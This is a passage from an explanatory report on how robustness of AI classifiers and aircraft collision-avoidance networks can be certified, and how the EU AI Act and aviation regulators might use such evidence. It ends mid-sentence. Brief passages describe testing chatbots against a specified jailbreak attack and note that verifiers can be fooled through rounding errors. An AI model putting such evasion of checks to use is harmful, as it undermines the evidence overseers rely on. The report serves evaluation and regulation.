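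The test assumes that the sample pictures are independent draws from the same distribution as the pictures in use, and that none of them appeared in training. It covers only one named attack, with a fixed norm and a fixed maximum change. Passing it supports a much weaker claim than a certificate against every attack of that size, but developers can use the test on models too large for bound propagation.

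The classifier that ignores its input would pass perfectly, since no attack can change its answer. A regulator therefore needs the ordinary error rate as well:

> error rate under attack ≤ ordinary error rate + adversarial risk

A model that mislabels 40% of unaltered pictures and has an adversarial risk of 5% may mislabel 45% under attack.

ζ is also easy to misread. It limits how often an unsafe model passes, which is different from the chance that a model which passed is unsafe. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 90 of them unsafe. With ζ at 5%, up to 4.5 unsafe models pass on average. If all ten safe models pass too, almost a third of the approved models are unsafe. A regulator who allows developers to resubmit failed models without a new sample makes this worse.

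Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, make a claim closer to what a regulator might want. Their method produces a table that gives a minimum radius for each level of the model's confidence. A row might read "at least 90% confident: radius 0.02". The guarantee is that, among inputs with at least that confidence, fewer than a stated share have a smaller radius:

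> Pr(radius < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p

ρ is the radius in the table and κ is the confidence level. ε limits how often an input is both that confident and less robust than the table indicates, and p is the smallest share of inputs that must reach the confidence level for the guarantee to apply. In one set of experiments, ε was 0.0001 and p was 0.01, so the limit was 1%. The whole procedure may fail with probability δ, also 1%.

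This required a sample of 989,534 pictures. The sample size depends on ε and δ but not on the size of the network or the number of pixels, so the same number would be enough for a much larger model. The computer time would still rise, because each picture needs its own check. On a network with about nine million parameters, the run took around five hours.

Blohm and colleagues also assume independent draws from the distribution in use. They didn't have a million new pictures, so they added random noise to the ones they had. Results on new test data were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 trials on 40 networks. The researchers attribute most of the 19 exceptions to unrepresentative samples, which is plausible, but a regulator's sample could be unrepresentative too.

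They also prove what happens if the sample comes from a slightly different distribution. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The limit then rises to:

> (ε + Λ) / (p − Λ)

With the figures above, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. A hospital's new scanner could easily cause a larger change than that. The guarantee for the most confident 1% of inputs is therefore very fragile, and a guarantee for half of all inputs would be much less fragile.

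The meaning of the table depends on how the method measures each picture's radius. A formal verifier gives distances within which no attack can succeed. The larger networks required an attack program instead, which gives distances within which that program found no successful attack. A better attack might succeed at a shorter distance, so a regulator should check which approach each developer used before comparing two tables.

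Both tests apply to ordinary inputs that an attacker then modifies. Neither limit applies if the attacker can also choose the starting picture, because the attacker isn't drawing it from the population.

### What developers can certify for language models

Some of these methods can extend to text classifiers. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance for sequence classifiers. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. A developer could use such a certificate to show that a spam filter's verdict on a message stays the same after any three edits.

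Edit distance, however, is a poor measure of meaning. "How do I pick a lock?" becomes "How do I pick a sock?" with one edit, and a filter for burglary advice ought to treat them differently. "What is the best way to open a door without its key?" is many edits from the original, though the request is much the same. A certificate for three edits would require the filter to give the same answer to some questions with different meanings, and it would not cover most rewordings. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with altered digits, and it is worse for text because rewording is so easy.

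Weber guarantees a limit on how much worse a model's average performance could be on any population within a stated distance of the original one, using only the model's outputs. The tests included BERT, an early language model, and a change in the mix of labels in Yelp reviews. A firm that sorts customer complaints could use such a limit to plan for a change in the mix of complaints, if it can justify the stated distance. The model could still make an error on any particular complaint.

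These methods do not carry over to a chatbot's free text. Smoothing picks the most common label across many noisy copies of an input, so it needs a short list of possible labels, but two good answers to a question may share hardly any words. It would also be slow, since generating 100,000 answers for a single prompt at one second each would take about 28 hours on one machine. Lipschitz methods rely on limiting a model's sensitivity to changes in its input, and Hu and colleagues note that attention, a central component of modern language models, has no straightforward limit of this kind.

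A developer can certify a narrower decision, such as whether a filter in front of the chatbot labels a prompt harmful. But a certificate for the filter is no evidence that the chatbot will respond well to the prompts that get through.

The developer could also run a statistical test in the style of PROSAC on the chatbot itself. It would draw prompts at random, apply a specified attack to each and have a judge decide which answers are harmful. If none of 299 independent prompts led to a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate would be 1%, assuming the judge made no mistakes. The limit would apply only to that attack on prompts like those in the sample, so it would not cover new kinds of attack.

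## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A neural network that helps aircraft avoid each other may need only five numbers as input, whereas a chatbot can receive any text. With so few inputs, engineers can prove claims about a whole range of situations, not just about small changes to single images. The best-studied example is an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One group of researchers proved that the prototype's networks give sensible advice in many encounters, but another group later found encounters in which the same networks steer a drone into a near collision.

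### From a table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu, the version for drones, recommends turns. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the table took over 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft electronics, and that 45 neural networks totaling under 3 MB could replace it.

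The system has seven inputs. Two of them determine which network it uses: the previous advice, with five options, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values. The chosen network receives the other five: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

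Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone:

- **Distance:** 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- **Direction to the intruder:** within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- **Intruder's heading relative to the drone's:** at least 3.10 radians (177.6 degrees), so almost exactly opposite
- **Drone's speed:** at least 980 feet per second
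- **Intruder's speed:** at least 960 feet per second
- **Required output:** "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

U is every combination of inputs within these ranges, and P is the last line. The researchers proved the property for 42 networks. They left out the three for encounters in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual competition for verification software that tested all 45 networks. The property fails on exactly the three that the researchers left out. Omitting them was reasonable, because aircraft at different altitudes have less need to turn. But a regulator who is told that the property was proved for 42 networks should ask about the others.

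### How a solver splits the cases

The solver looks for a violation, which here is an input within the ranges that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The search is hard because of the network's 300 hidden units, called ReLUs. Each one passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If it were known which units were on (passing on their number) and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods would quickly find a violation or show that none exists.

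A network with two such units shows how the solver proceeds:

> output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method from the previous section, gives each unit a range of 0 to 1 and the output a range of 0 to 2, which is too loose to prove this. The solver considers separately the cases where the first unit is on and off. If the first unit is on, x is at least zero, the second unit must be off, and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds. If the claimed limit had been 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

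With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids most of them by delaying the splits. It allows a unit's values to violate the on/off rule temporarily, repairs them, and splits on the unit only after five repairs. One split can also settle other units, as in the example. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

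The competition gave each tool 116 seconds to check each of 186 property-network pairs. Three tools solved all of them, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. The 2026 times below are for PyRAT, one of the three.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time in 2017 | Result in 2026 | Time per network in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low "clear of conflict" score if the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours | Proved for all | 1–3 seconds |
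| 3: some turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours | Proved for all | 1–3 seconds |
| 6: "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours | Proved | 10 seconds |
| 7: no strong turn while vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – | Violated | 2 seconds |
| 8: after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours | Violated | 1 second |

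Faster computers account for some of the improvement. Property 7 shows the danger of reading too much into an unfinished proof. In 2017 the solver ran out of time without finding a violation, and a reader could easily have mistaken that for mild evidence that none existed.

### How far to trust the solver

Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Katz and colleagues reported violations in 35 of 36 networks. People judged this behaviour acceptable only afterwards, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That judgement may well be right, but a developer who can drop a property after it fails can always produce a clean record, so a regulator should ask for the list of properties before the tests begin.

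The 2026 tools found violations on 34 of the same 36 networks and proved the property for the other two. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) also gives a count of 34. Rounding could explain why Reluplex's results differed, since it used ordinary computer arithmetic, which its developers acknowledged did not guarantee correct answers. The 2023 paper also measures how common violations are. On one network, at least 2.35% of the inputs covered by property 2 violate it. A violation this common matters much more than a single odd point, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish between them.

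Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The answer "the property holds" is harder to check unless the tool also produces a proof that other software can read. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The overall winner gave only one such answer, but a regulator should still ask for the same result from two independently written tools.

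### From correct advice to a safe encounter

At the speeds in property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves it only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Researchers define a near mid-air collision for this system as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the drone will have a near collision even if the network satisfies property 3, because it needed to turn many seconds earlier. The property also doesn't specify which way to turn.

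Sensor error creates another gap, because the proof applies to the readings the network receives, not to the aircraft's actual positions. Engineers can allow for this by enlarging U. If the distance reading may be wrong by 100 feet, they should prove the property for readings from 1,400 to 1,900 feet. Delay is harder to allow for in a proof about a single output. If a remote pilot takes five seconds to respond, the two aircraft fly another 9,700 feet between them, and the advice no longer fits their positions.

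The system also gives new advice every second, and each piece of advice affects the next. A left turn followed by a right turn can put the drone back where it started, even if each turn looked sensible on its own.

Finite-precision arithmetic matters most when two scores are almost equal. The competition's organisers now run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If a violation depends on a difference of 0.0001 or less, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the result does not count as proof that another tool was wrong. Ladner and colleagues accept that these cases may come out differently on other software. A margin for rounding error, like the one for image certificates, would avoid the problem.

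### Checking the whole loop

A proof that the drone avoids collisions has to account for the motion of both aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this under assumptions that make collisions easier to avoid: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. If the system fails under these assumptions, the failure can't be blamed on difficult conditions.

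They changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. This leaves a finite number of cases, so a computer can run the network on each one. They then started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advice that led there. If these steps reached a state where the aircraft were still beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, they had found a complete path to a near collision.

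The search found such paths in less than a minute, and they also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one, a slow drone begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but can't get out of the way in time. In another, more worrying case, the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system directs it to turn back into that path. Developers often judge these systems by whether they reduce the total number of near collisions in simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some that would not have happened without it.

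Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, drawn evenly from the whole operating range, and about one in 88,000 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million. As with image classifiers, failures that rarely occur by chance are easy to find for someone who searches for them.

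When Bak and Tran limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove that the version with rounding was safe. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It has three important limits:

- **Speed:** 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise, so the proof is useless for most drones. With the drone at 964 feet per second, the original system had a near collision.
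- **Rounding:** the proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs. A manufacturer could build one, and Bak and Tran expect only a small loss of performance.
- **Timing:** the proof checks for collisions once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second.

The researchers say they could extend the method to cover the time between checks by enlarging the set of dangerous states, but this would make the proof harder.

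Other work makes different compromises. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verifies two open-source systems that resemble early versions of ACAS X, because some of the real systems were not public. Bak and Tran describe an analysis of one of the open-source systems, HorizontalCAS, that could allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. But the analysis fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, used smaller networks, and still took 227 hours of processor time. Neither proof is simply stronger than the other, so a regulator has to compare their assumptions one by one.

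### The European regulator's approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper as non-binding guidance. Its central idea is the operational design domain. A developer describes the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and builds the system to detect inputs that fall outside them.

For ACAS Xu, the description could start with distances up to 60,760 feet, drone speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200. The data needs to cover combinations of values as well as each range, because the worst failures involve combinations, such as a slow drone and a fast intruder. If a developer divides each of the five inputs into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations, and a million examples could provide ten for each. With 50 inputs there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations, too many for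 any data set to cover.

Conditions like these are simple to monitor, because software can compare every reading with its limits. It can also check the assumption that the intruder flies straight, by predicting the intruder's next position and comparing the prediction with the next reading. But the system needs a fallback for when a check fails, such as a pre-planned manoeuvre or a handover to a remote pilot, and the fallback needs time to work. A ten-second handover uses up a third of the system's range if the aircraft are closing at 2,000 feet per second.

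A monitor would not have caught the failures that Bak and Tran found, because those encounters were inside the declared operating range. The developer would have to fix the networks or narrow the range to conditions backed by good evidence. A regulator should therefore compare the declared range with the conditions that the proofs cover, and ask what evidence supports the rest of the range.

EASA also published a joint report on proof methods in 2023 with Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. Collins supplied one of the competition's test problems, a set of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties to be proved limit how far the estimate may move when sensor readings change. Others test more than the stability of the output. They use engineers' knowledge of how the component behaves to require that signs of more wear never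 lead to a longer predicted life. Seven tools solved all 62 cases and found violations in 17.

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, which cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Ryan also reports that a new version of the concept paper, released in June, extends the work to advanced automation, including operations with no human present. A drone that follows ACAS Xu's advice without waiting for a pilot might count as advanced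 automation, which the first proposal doesn't cover.

### Which conditions a regulator can enforce

The most helpful feature of this case is its small number of measurable inputs. A developer can make "drone speed of at least 1,000 feet per second" a condition of a proof, the drone can check it every second, and an inspector can check it afterwards from the flight records. The intruder's behaviour is a partial exception because the drone can observe it but not control it.

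Aviation regulators can also limit a drone to certain speeds or airspace, or ground every aircraft of the same type after a failure. If a proof holds only within certain limits, the regulator can make those limits a condition of approval. Pr(u outside U) therefore depends partly on policy.

Incident reports give the regulator evidence about what the proof left out. EU law requires pilots to report near collisions. If these reports show that intruder aircraft often turn during encounters, a proof that assumes straight flight covers fewer real cases than expected. Even one report can reveal a false assumption, though reports will not give a reliable rate for very rare failures.

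A general-purpose model lacks the first of these, because its inputs are text, images and files of almost any kind, and no short list of ranges describes them. The competition includes a small attempt at verifying text classifiers, which shows the difficulty. It converted each sentence into 30 numbers, drew a box around the numbers for several rewordings, and tested whether a small network gave every point in the box the same label. The network did so for 418 of 1,080 boxes. Software can check whether a new sentence falls inside a box, but most will not, and a sentence that does may still differ in meaning from the rewordings. A proof about the whole loop would also require a model of the world in which the system acts, and nobody has one as reliable as the equations for a turning aircraft.

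Regulators have only partial power to restrict the operation of AI systems. A regulator can forbid a hospital to use a model for diagnosis, much as it can keep a drone out of busy airspace. But the same model may be running in thousands of other products, and if the developer has published its weights, no one can recall every copy. Incident reporting would be the easiest of the three to build, though it would first need agreed definitions of an incident as clear as "within 500 feet".

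## The EU AI Act's robustness requirement

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, will give regulators some of these powers over AI used in areas such as lending, hiring and medical devices. The Act requires these "high-risk" systems to be robust but doesn't specify how robust or against what. In most cases, the company that sells the system decides whether the evidence is good enough.

An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, must now comply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products that EU safety law covers, such as machinery, has until August 2, 2028.

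### What Articles 13 and 15 require

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. The deployer therefore learns something about U and about what might lie outside it. But Article 13, like the US rating form, doesn't require an estimate of how often those circumstances will occur.

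*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, FAccT 2025), concludes that the Act's robustness requirement covers unintentional problems and its cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attacks. A blurred X-ray from a new scanner is a robustness problem, while an X-ray altered to fool the classifier is a cybersecurity problem. Machine-learning researchers call both "robustness", so a paper on "certified robustness" against attackers is mostly evidence about cybersecurity in the Act's sense. The AI Act also accepts certificates under an older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, as evidence of cybersecurity. That law's definition of cybersecurity includes accidents, so it is unclear which definition applies.

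Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, which suggests a stricter standard for accidents. Nolte and colleagues think this may be because providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers. That is understandable, but it means the weaker wording applies to attacks, the threat that can push the coverage gap towards one. The Act limits both standards by taking account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and by allowing some "acceptable" remaining risk.

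The Act does not define "robustness", "accuracy", "lifecycle", "consistent" performance, "vulnerability" or "model flaws". The choice of accuracy measure matters because developers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy when conditions get worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default. With clean data, a model flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 50 good borrowers, so it is right 94% of the time. With noisy data, it flags 20 defaulters and wrongly flags 40 good borrowers, so it is right 93% of the time. The provider can report a drop of one percentage point, although the model now catches half as many defaulters.

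Article 15 also applies to the whole system, whereas most certificates cover only a model. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component, such as the sensors, databases and software that prepare the inputs, and then combine the results. A certificate for the model is therefore only part of the evidence.

### Who can reject an assumption

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring and most other stand-alone uses, the provider does this itself. The table shows what happens to the file at each step.

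| Step | What happens | Who can reject an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The provider identifies risks, chooses tests and writes the technical documentation | The provider's staff |
| Conformity assessment, most stand-alone uses | The provider checks its own file and declares that the system complies | The provider's staff |
| Conformity assessment, some biometric systems and many regulated products | An outside "notified body" examines the file | The notified body, by refusing a certificate |
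| Purchase and use | The deployer reads the instructions and monitors the system | The deployer, by not buying the system or by suspending its use |
| After sale | The provider collects performance data and reports serious incidents | The market surveillance authority, by ordering changes or a withdrawal |

Under the Act, nobody outside the vendor has to examine a credit system's assumptions before banks start using it. The Act requires the vendor to have a quality management system, but it doesn't require reviewers to be independent of the developers. US guidance on bank models recommends that independence. A bank that buys the system could do some of the independent review itself, if the vendor gives it enough information.

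The authority can demand the documentation and test the system, but only once it has a reason to look. For AI that banks use in lending, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, which has experience with models. If misstatements on application forms rise from 8% to 15%, the result may be more bad loans but no "serious incident" to report, so the provider has to catch the change through its monitoring plan. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on monitoring after sale among the documents the European Commission must publish.

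### The missing standards

The Act relies on technical standards to define "appropriate". If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply. An authority that disputes this has to show why the system falls short.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes the delays. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. A year later they had published one of the requested standards, on quality management. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the content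 of each published standard before deciding whether to list it.

The standard for robustness is further behind. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor expected a draft called prEN 18229-2 to become the main standard for accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed that draft under transparency and included no robustness standard in the series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that work on a separate robustness part began on August 4, 2026, less than 16 months before the credit rules apply. Another draft, prEN 18282, deals with attacks. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers poisoned training data, adversarial examples and model flaws.

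Even a finished standard may be too general. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness claim means little unless it specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate. These details correspond closely to P and U. The paper finds that the planned standards are meant to cover all sectors and lack these details, and proposes adding layers for particular contexts.

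The public also struggles to see who makes these choices. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Openness matters for robustness because whoever writes the standard may in effect choose U for thousands of products.

International standards are more advanced, but following them does not bring the EU's presumption of compliance. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove properties of a neural network mathematically. A companion draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), says that formal and statistical assessments both need a description of the domain of use and the disturbances the system is likely to meet. It also refers developers to 24029-2 for the effects of different number formats and reordered calculations,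 which can cause the kinds of rounding problem that Szász and colleagues exploited to fool verifiers.

The draft is the closest equivalent in this area to the 2011 bank guidance. Developers must justify their thresholds, test disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations, and check robustness again if new hardware changes the arithmetic. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect representative data and test it against the original thresholds. The draft also distinguishes between robustness inside and outside the intended domain. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is a problem inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing on Austrian German doesn't extend the approved use, but users learn what to expect if they go beyond it.

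### What Spain's supervisor recommends

Until the European standards are available, providers can use a non-binding robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). The guide recommends that a system detect when it is operating outside its intended domain and be able to stop safely. It also recommends that providers document their robustness metrics and thresholds and explain how to interpret them.

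AESIA distinguishes several properties to test. Stability and sensitivity concern how far the output may move when the input changes. For an insulin pump, the dose has to stay within the manufacturer's limits. Relevance is whether the system relies on the right factors. Reachability tests are for systems that act repeatedly, and check whether their decisions could lead to a state they must avoid. Bak and Tran checked this for drones.

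One of its examples is a system that detects false reports. The worst error is to label a true report false, because people may then fail to deal with it properly. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each (ten words in a 200-word report), and checks whether the labels stay the same.

This test is easy to run and useful for detecting accidental dependence on particular keywords. But random changes don't resemble the choices of someone trying to get a false report accepted, and some of them change the meaning, which is also a problem with edit distance. AESIA acknowledges that local tests can't show with certainty how a system behaves on other inputs, and suggests making the tests as extensive as possible, though the result would still be an average.

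### Filing the credit certificate

Suppose the lender from the first section estimated its scoring formula's weights of 3 and 1 from past loans and sells the formula to banks. It files its certificate, which proves that an applicant who clears the threshold by 0.4 stays approved if neither input is wrong by more than 0.1. If staff had chosen the weights themselves, the formula might not count as AI, because Nolte and colleagues treat human-defined rules as outside the Act.

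| Requirement | What the certificate contributes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Nothing | How often approved applicants repay, overall and by group |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Proof against errors of up to 0.1 in both inputs | The share of larger errors, and what happens if data are missing or a component fails |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | The same proof, for deliberate changes of up to 0.1 | Who could make larger changes, and how the provider protects the model and its training data |
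| Consistency (Article 15) | Proof for one version of the formula | New tests after each retraining |
| Instructions (Article 13) | A tested limit of 0.1 | The 8% of applicants beyond the limit, and circumstances that would raise that share |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | A quantity to monitor | A schedule of audits and a level that triggers action |

The line between robustness and cybersecurity is hard to draw here. An applicant who overstates the first input by 0.15 may have misread the form or may be lying. The effect on the score is the same, but a mistake is a robustness problem, while a lie is closer to a cybersecurity problem, if an ordinary lie counts as exploiting a weakness in the system at all. The provider often won't be able to tell which occurred, so it should report the combined figure under both headings.

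The larger omission is that the certificate protects the lender from approving people by mistake but does not protect applicants from being wrongly refused. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so wrongful refusals matter at least as much as mistaken approvals. Anyone refused by a margin of less than 0.4 might have been approved if both inputs had been up to 0.1 higher. The file should include the number of people this affects, and the bank could have a loan officer check their data before refusing them.

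Monitoring is comparatively easy. If the bank audits 400 random applications a year, it should find about 32 with errors above 0.1 when the true rate is 8%, and about 60 when it is 15%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. With 50 applications, the expected numbers are 4 and 7.5, which are much harder to tell apart.

### An authority that fixes the failure rate first

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose replacing "appropriate" with a number. An authority first publicly sets δ, the highest acceptable chance of failure, and ε, the range of input changes the system must withstand. The developer then calculates an upper limit on the system's failure rate and passes if that limit is no higher than δ.

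For each test picture, the software makes random changes within ε and records the highest score the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the software uses the curve to calculate the chance that the system picks a wrong answer. It averages this chance over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error. The software needs only the system's outputs, so an outside tester can repeat the calculation without seeing the model's weights.

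The first stage is the stronger part of the proposal because the party that benefits from a narrow U no longer chooses it, and the authority has to defend a number. For the credit system, an authority could require ε to cover 99% of the misstatements found in audits, which would cut the measured coverage gap from 8% to 1%. As with stress tests, the authority can choose badly, but outsiders can see and challenge the choice. Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has yet set such failure rates.

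The second stage is much weaker at the levels they have in mind. Their example is a car's emergency braking system with the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the truth. If the average failure chance in the sample is zero, the number of pictures needed is:

> n = ln(1/α) / (2 × δ²)

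With α and δ both at 1%, the test needs about 23,000 pictures, which is feasible. With δ at one in a billion, it needs 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures per second. The formula for error-free trials, used earlier for AI validators, gives 4.6 billion independent pictures. Even 4.6 billion error-free results wouldn't show that the system meets the target, because the target is a rate per hour and the test measures a chance per altered picture.

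Assuming a bell curve doesn't solve this. On the collision-avoidance networks from the previous section, estimates based on that assumption were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is impressive for ordinary failure rates, but an error of 0.1% is a million times the aviation target. For language models with random typing errors, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then fails. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until the scores fit one. If the developer can do this alone, it regains control of an assumption the authority was supposed to set, so the authority should have to approve any narrowing.

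The test also uses only pictures that the system labels correctly before any changes, so the regulator needs the ordinary error rate too, as with PROSAC. Levy and Perl exclude attackers and inputs outside ε, and they haven't tried the scheme on a deployed system. At a failure rate near 1%, their certificate could support a claim about accidental errors under Article 15, but it would add little evidence about cybersecurity.

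### Providers who know more than the regulator

An authority sees a limited number of test results, while the provider may know from its own work that a model is weak. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask whether rules can make providers act on that knowledge. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which pays it capped revenue that depends on later test results. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider whose model breaks the rules can't expect to recover its fee, while one with a compliant model can expect a profit. The Basel backtest didn't meet the condition that breaking the rules should be unprofitable, because a bank that understated its VaR could hold less capital even after penalties.

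Suppose a rule requires a model to be right more than 90% of the time. One possible licence multiplies the provider's stake by 1.05 for each correct answer and by 0.55 for each error. At exactly 90% accuracy, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the provider gains nothing on average. The stake grows 27-fold with 190 correct answers out of 200, if the cap allows it, and shrinks to about 4% of its starting value with 180.

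Some non-compliant models will still reach the cap by chance, but because their expected payment is no more than the fee, the probability of this is at most the fee divided by the cap. In an experiment on pictures of birds, the fee was 15 and the cap 250, so the probability was at most 6%. One model often relied on the background, because 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appeared against water. Its payment never covered the fee, while a model trained to rely less on the background reached the cap.

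The main theorem is that such a scheme can work perfectly only if the set of non-compliant models is closed and convex. Convex means that mixing two non-compliant models never produces a compliant one. This is necessary because a provider could randomly use one of two non-compliant models for each case. The expected payment would then be an average of the expected payments for the two models, so it couldn't exceed the fee unless at least one of those did. A regulator that counts the mixture as compliant therefore can't reward it without also rewarding at least one of the non-compliant models.

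Singh and colleagues include worst-case performance across groups among the measures that meet this condition, but a minimum accuracy for every group seems to fail it. Suppose the minimum is 75%. One credit model is right for 60% of women and 100% of men, and another is right for 100% of women and 60% of men. Both models break the rule, but choosing between them at random gives 80% accuracy for each group. This matters for the AI Act because it requires providers to report accuracy for specific groups. A regulator could prevent such mixing by testing each model in the system separately, if it has enough access to find them.

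The Act has no licences of this kind, and a scheme that required large stakes would favour rich companies over small ones with equally good models. The scheme also assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that the provider can't change the model afterwards. A modest version would fit existing practice better. The provider would state the error rate it expects before an authority draws a fresh sample, and would accept a fixed consequence if the results were clearly worse.

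## Risk reports and outside review of the most capable AI models

A credit model's provider can state an expected error rate because each loan is eventually repaid or not. Nobody can state a similar figure for the chance that a general-purpose model helps someone build a biological weapon, because a regulator can't wait for failures and count them. Developers of the most capable models therefore write arguments that their models are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the harm its models could do, and parts of some risk reports are close to safety cases.

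Both are conditional guarantees, because the conclusion holds only if the premises do. If the reasoning is valid, then:

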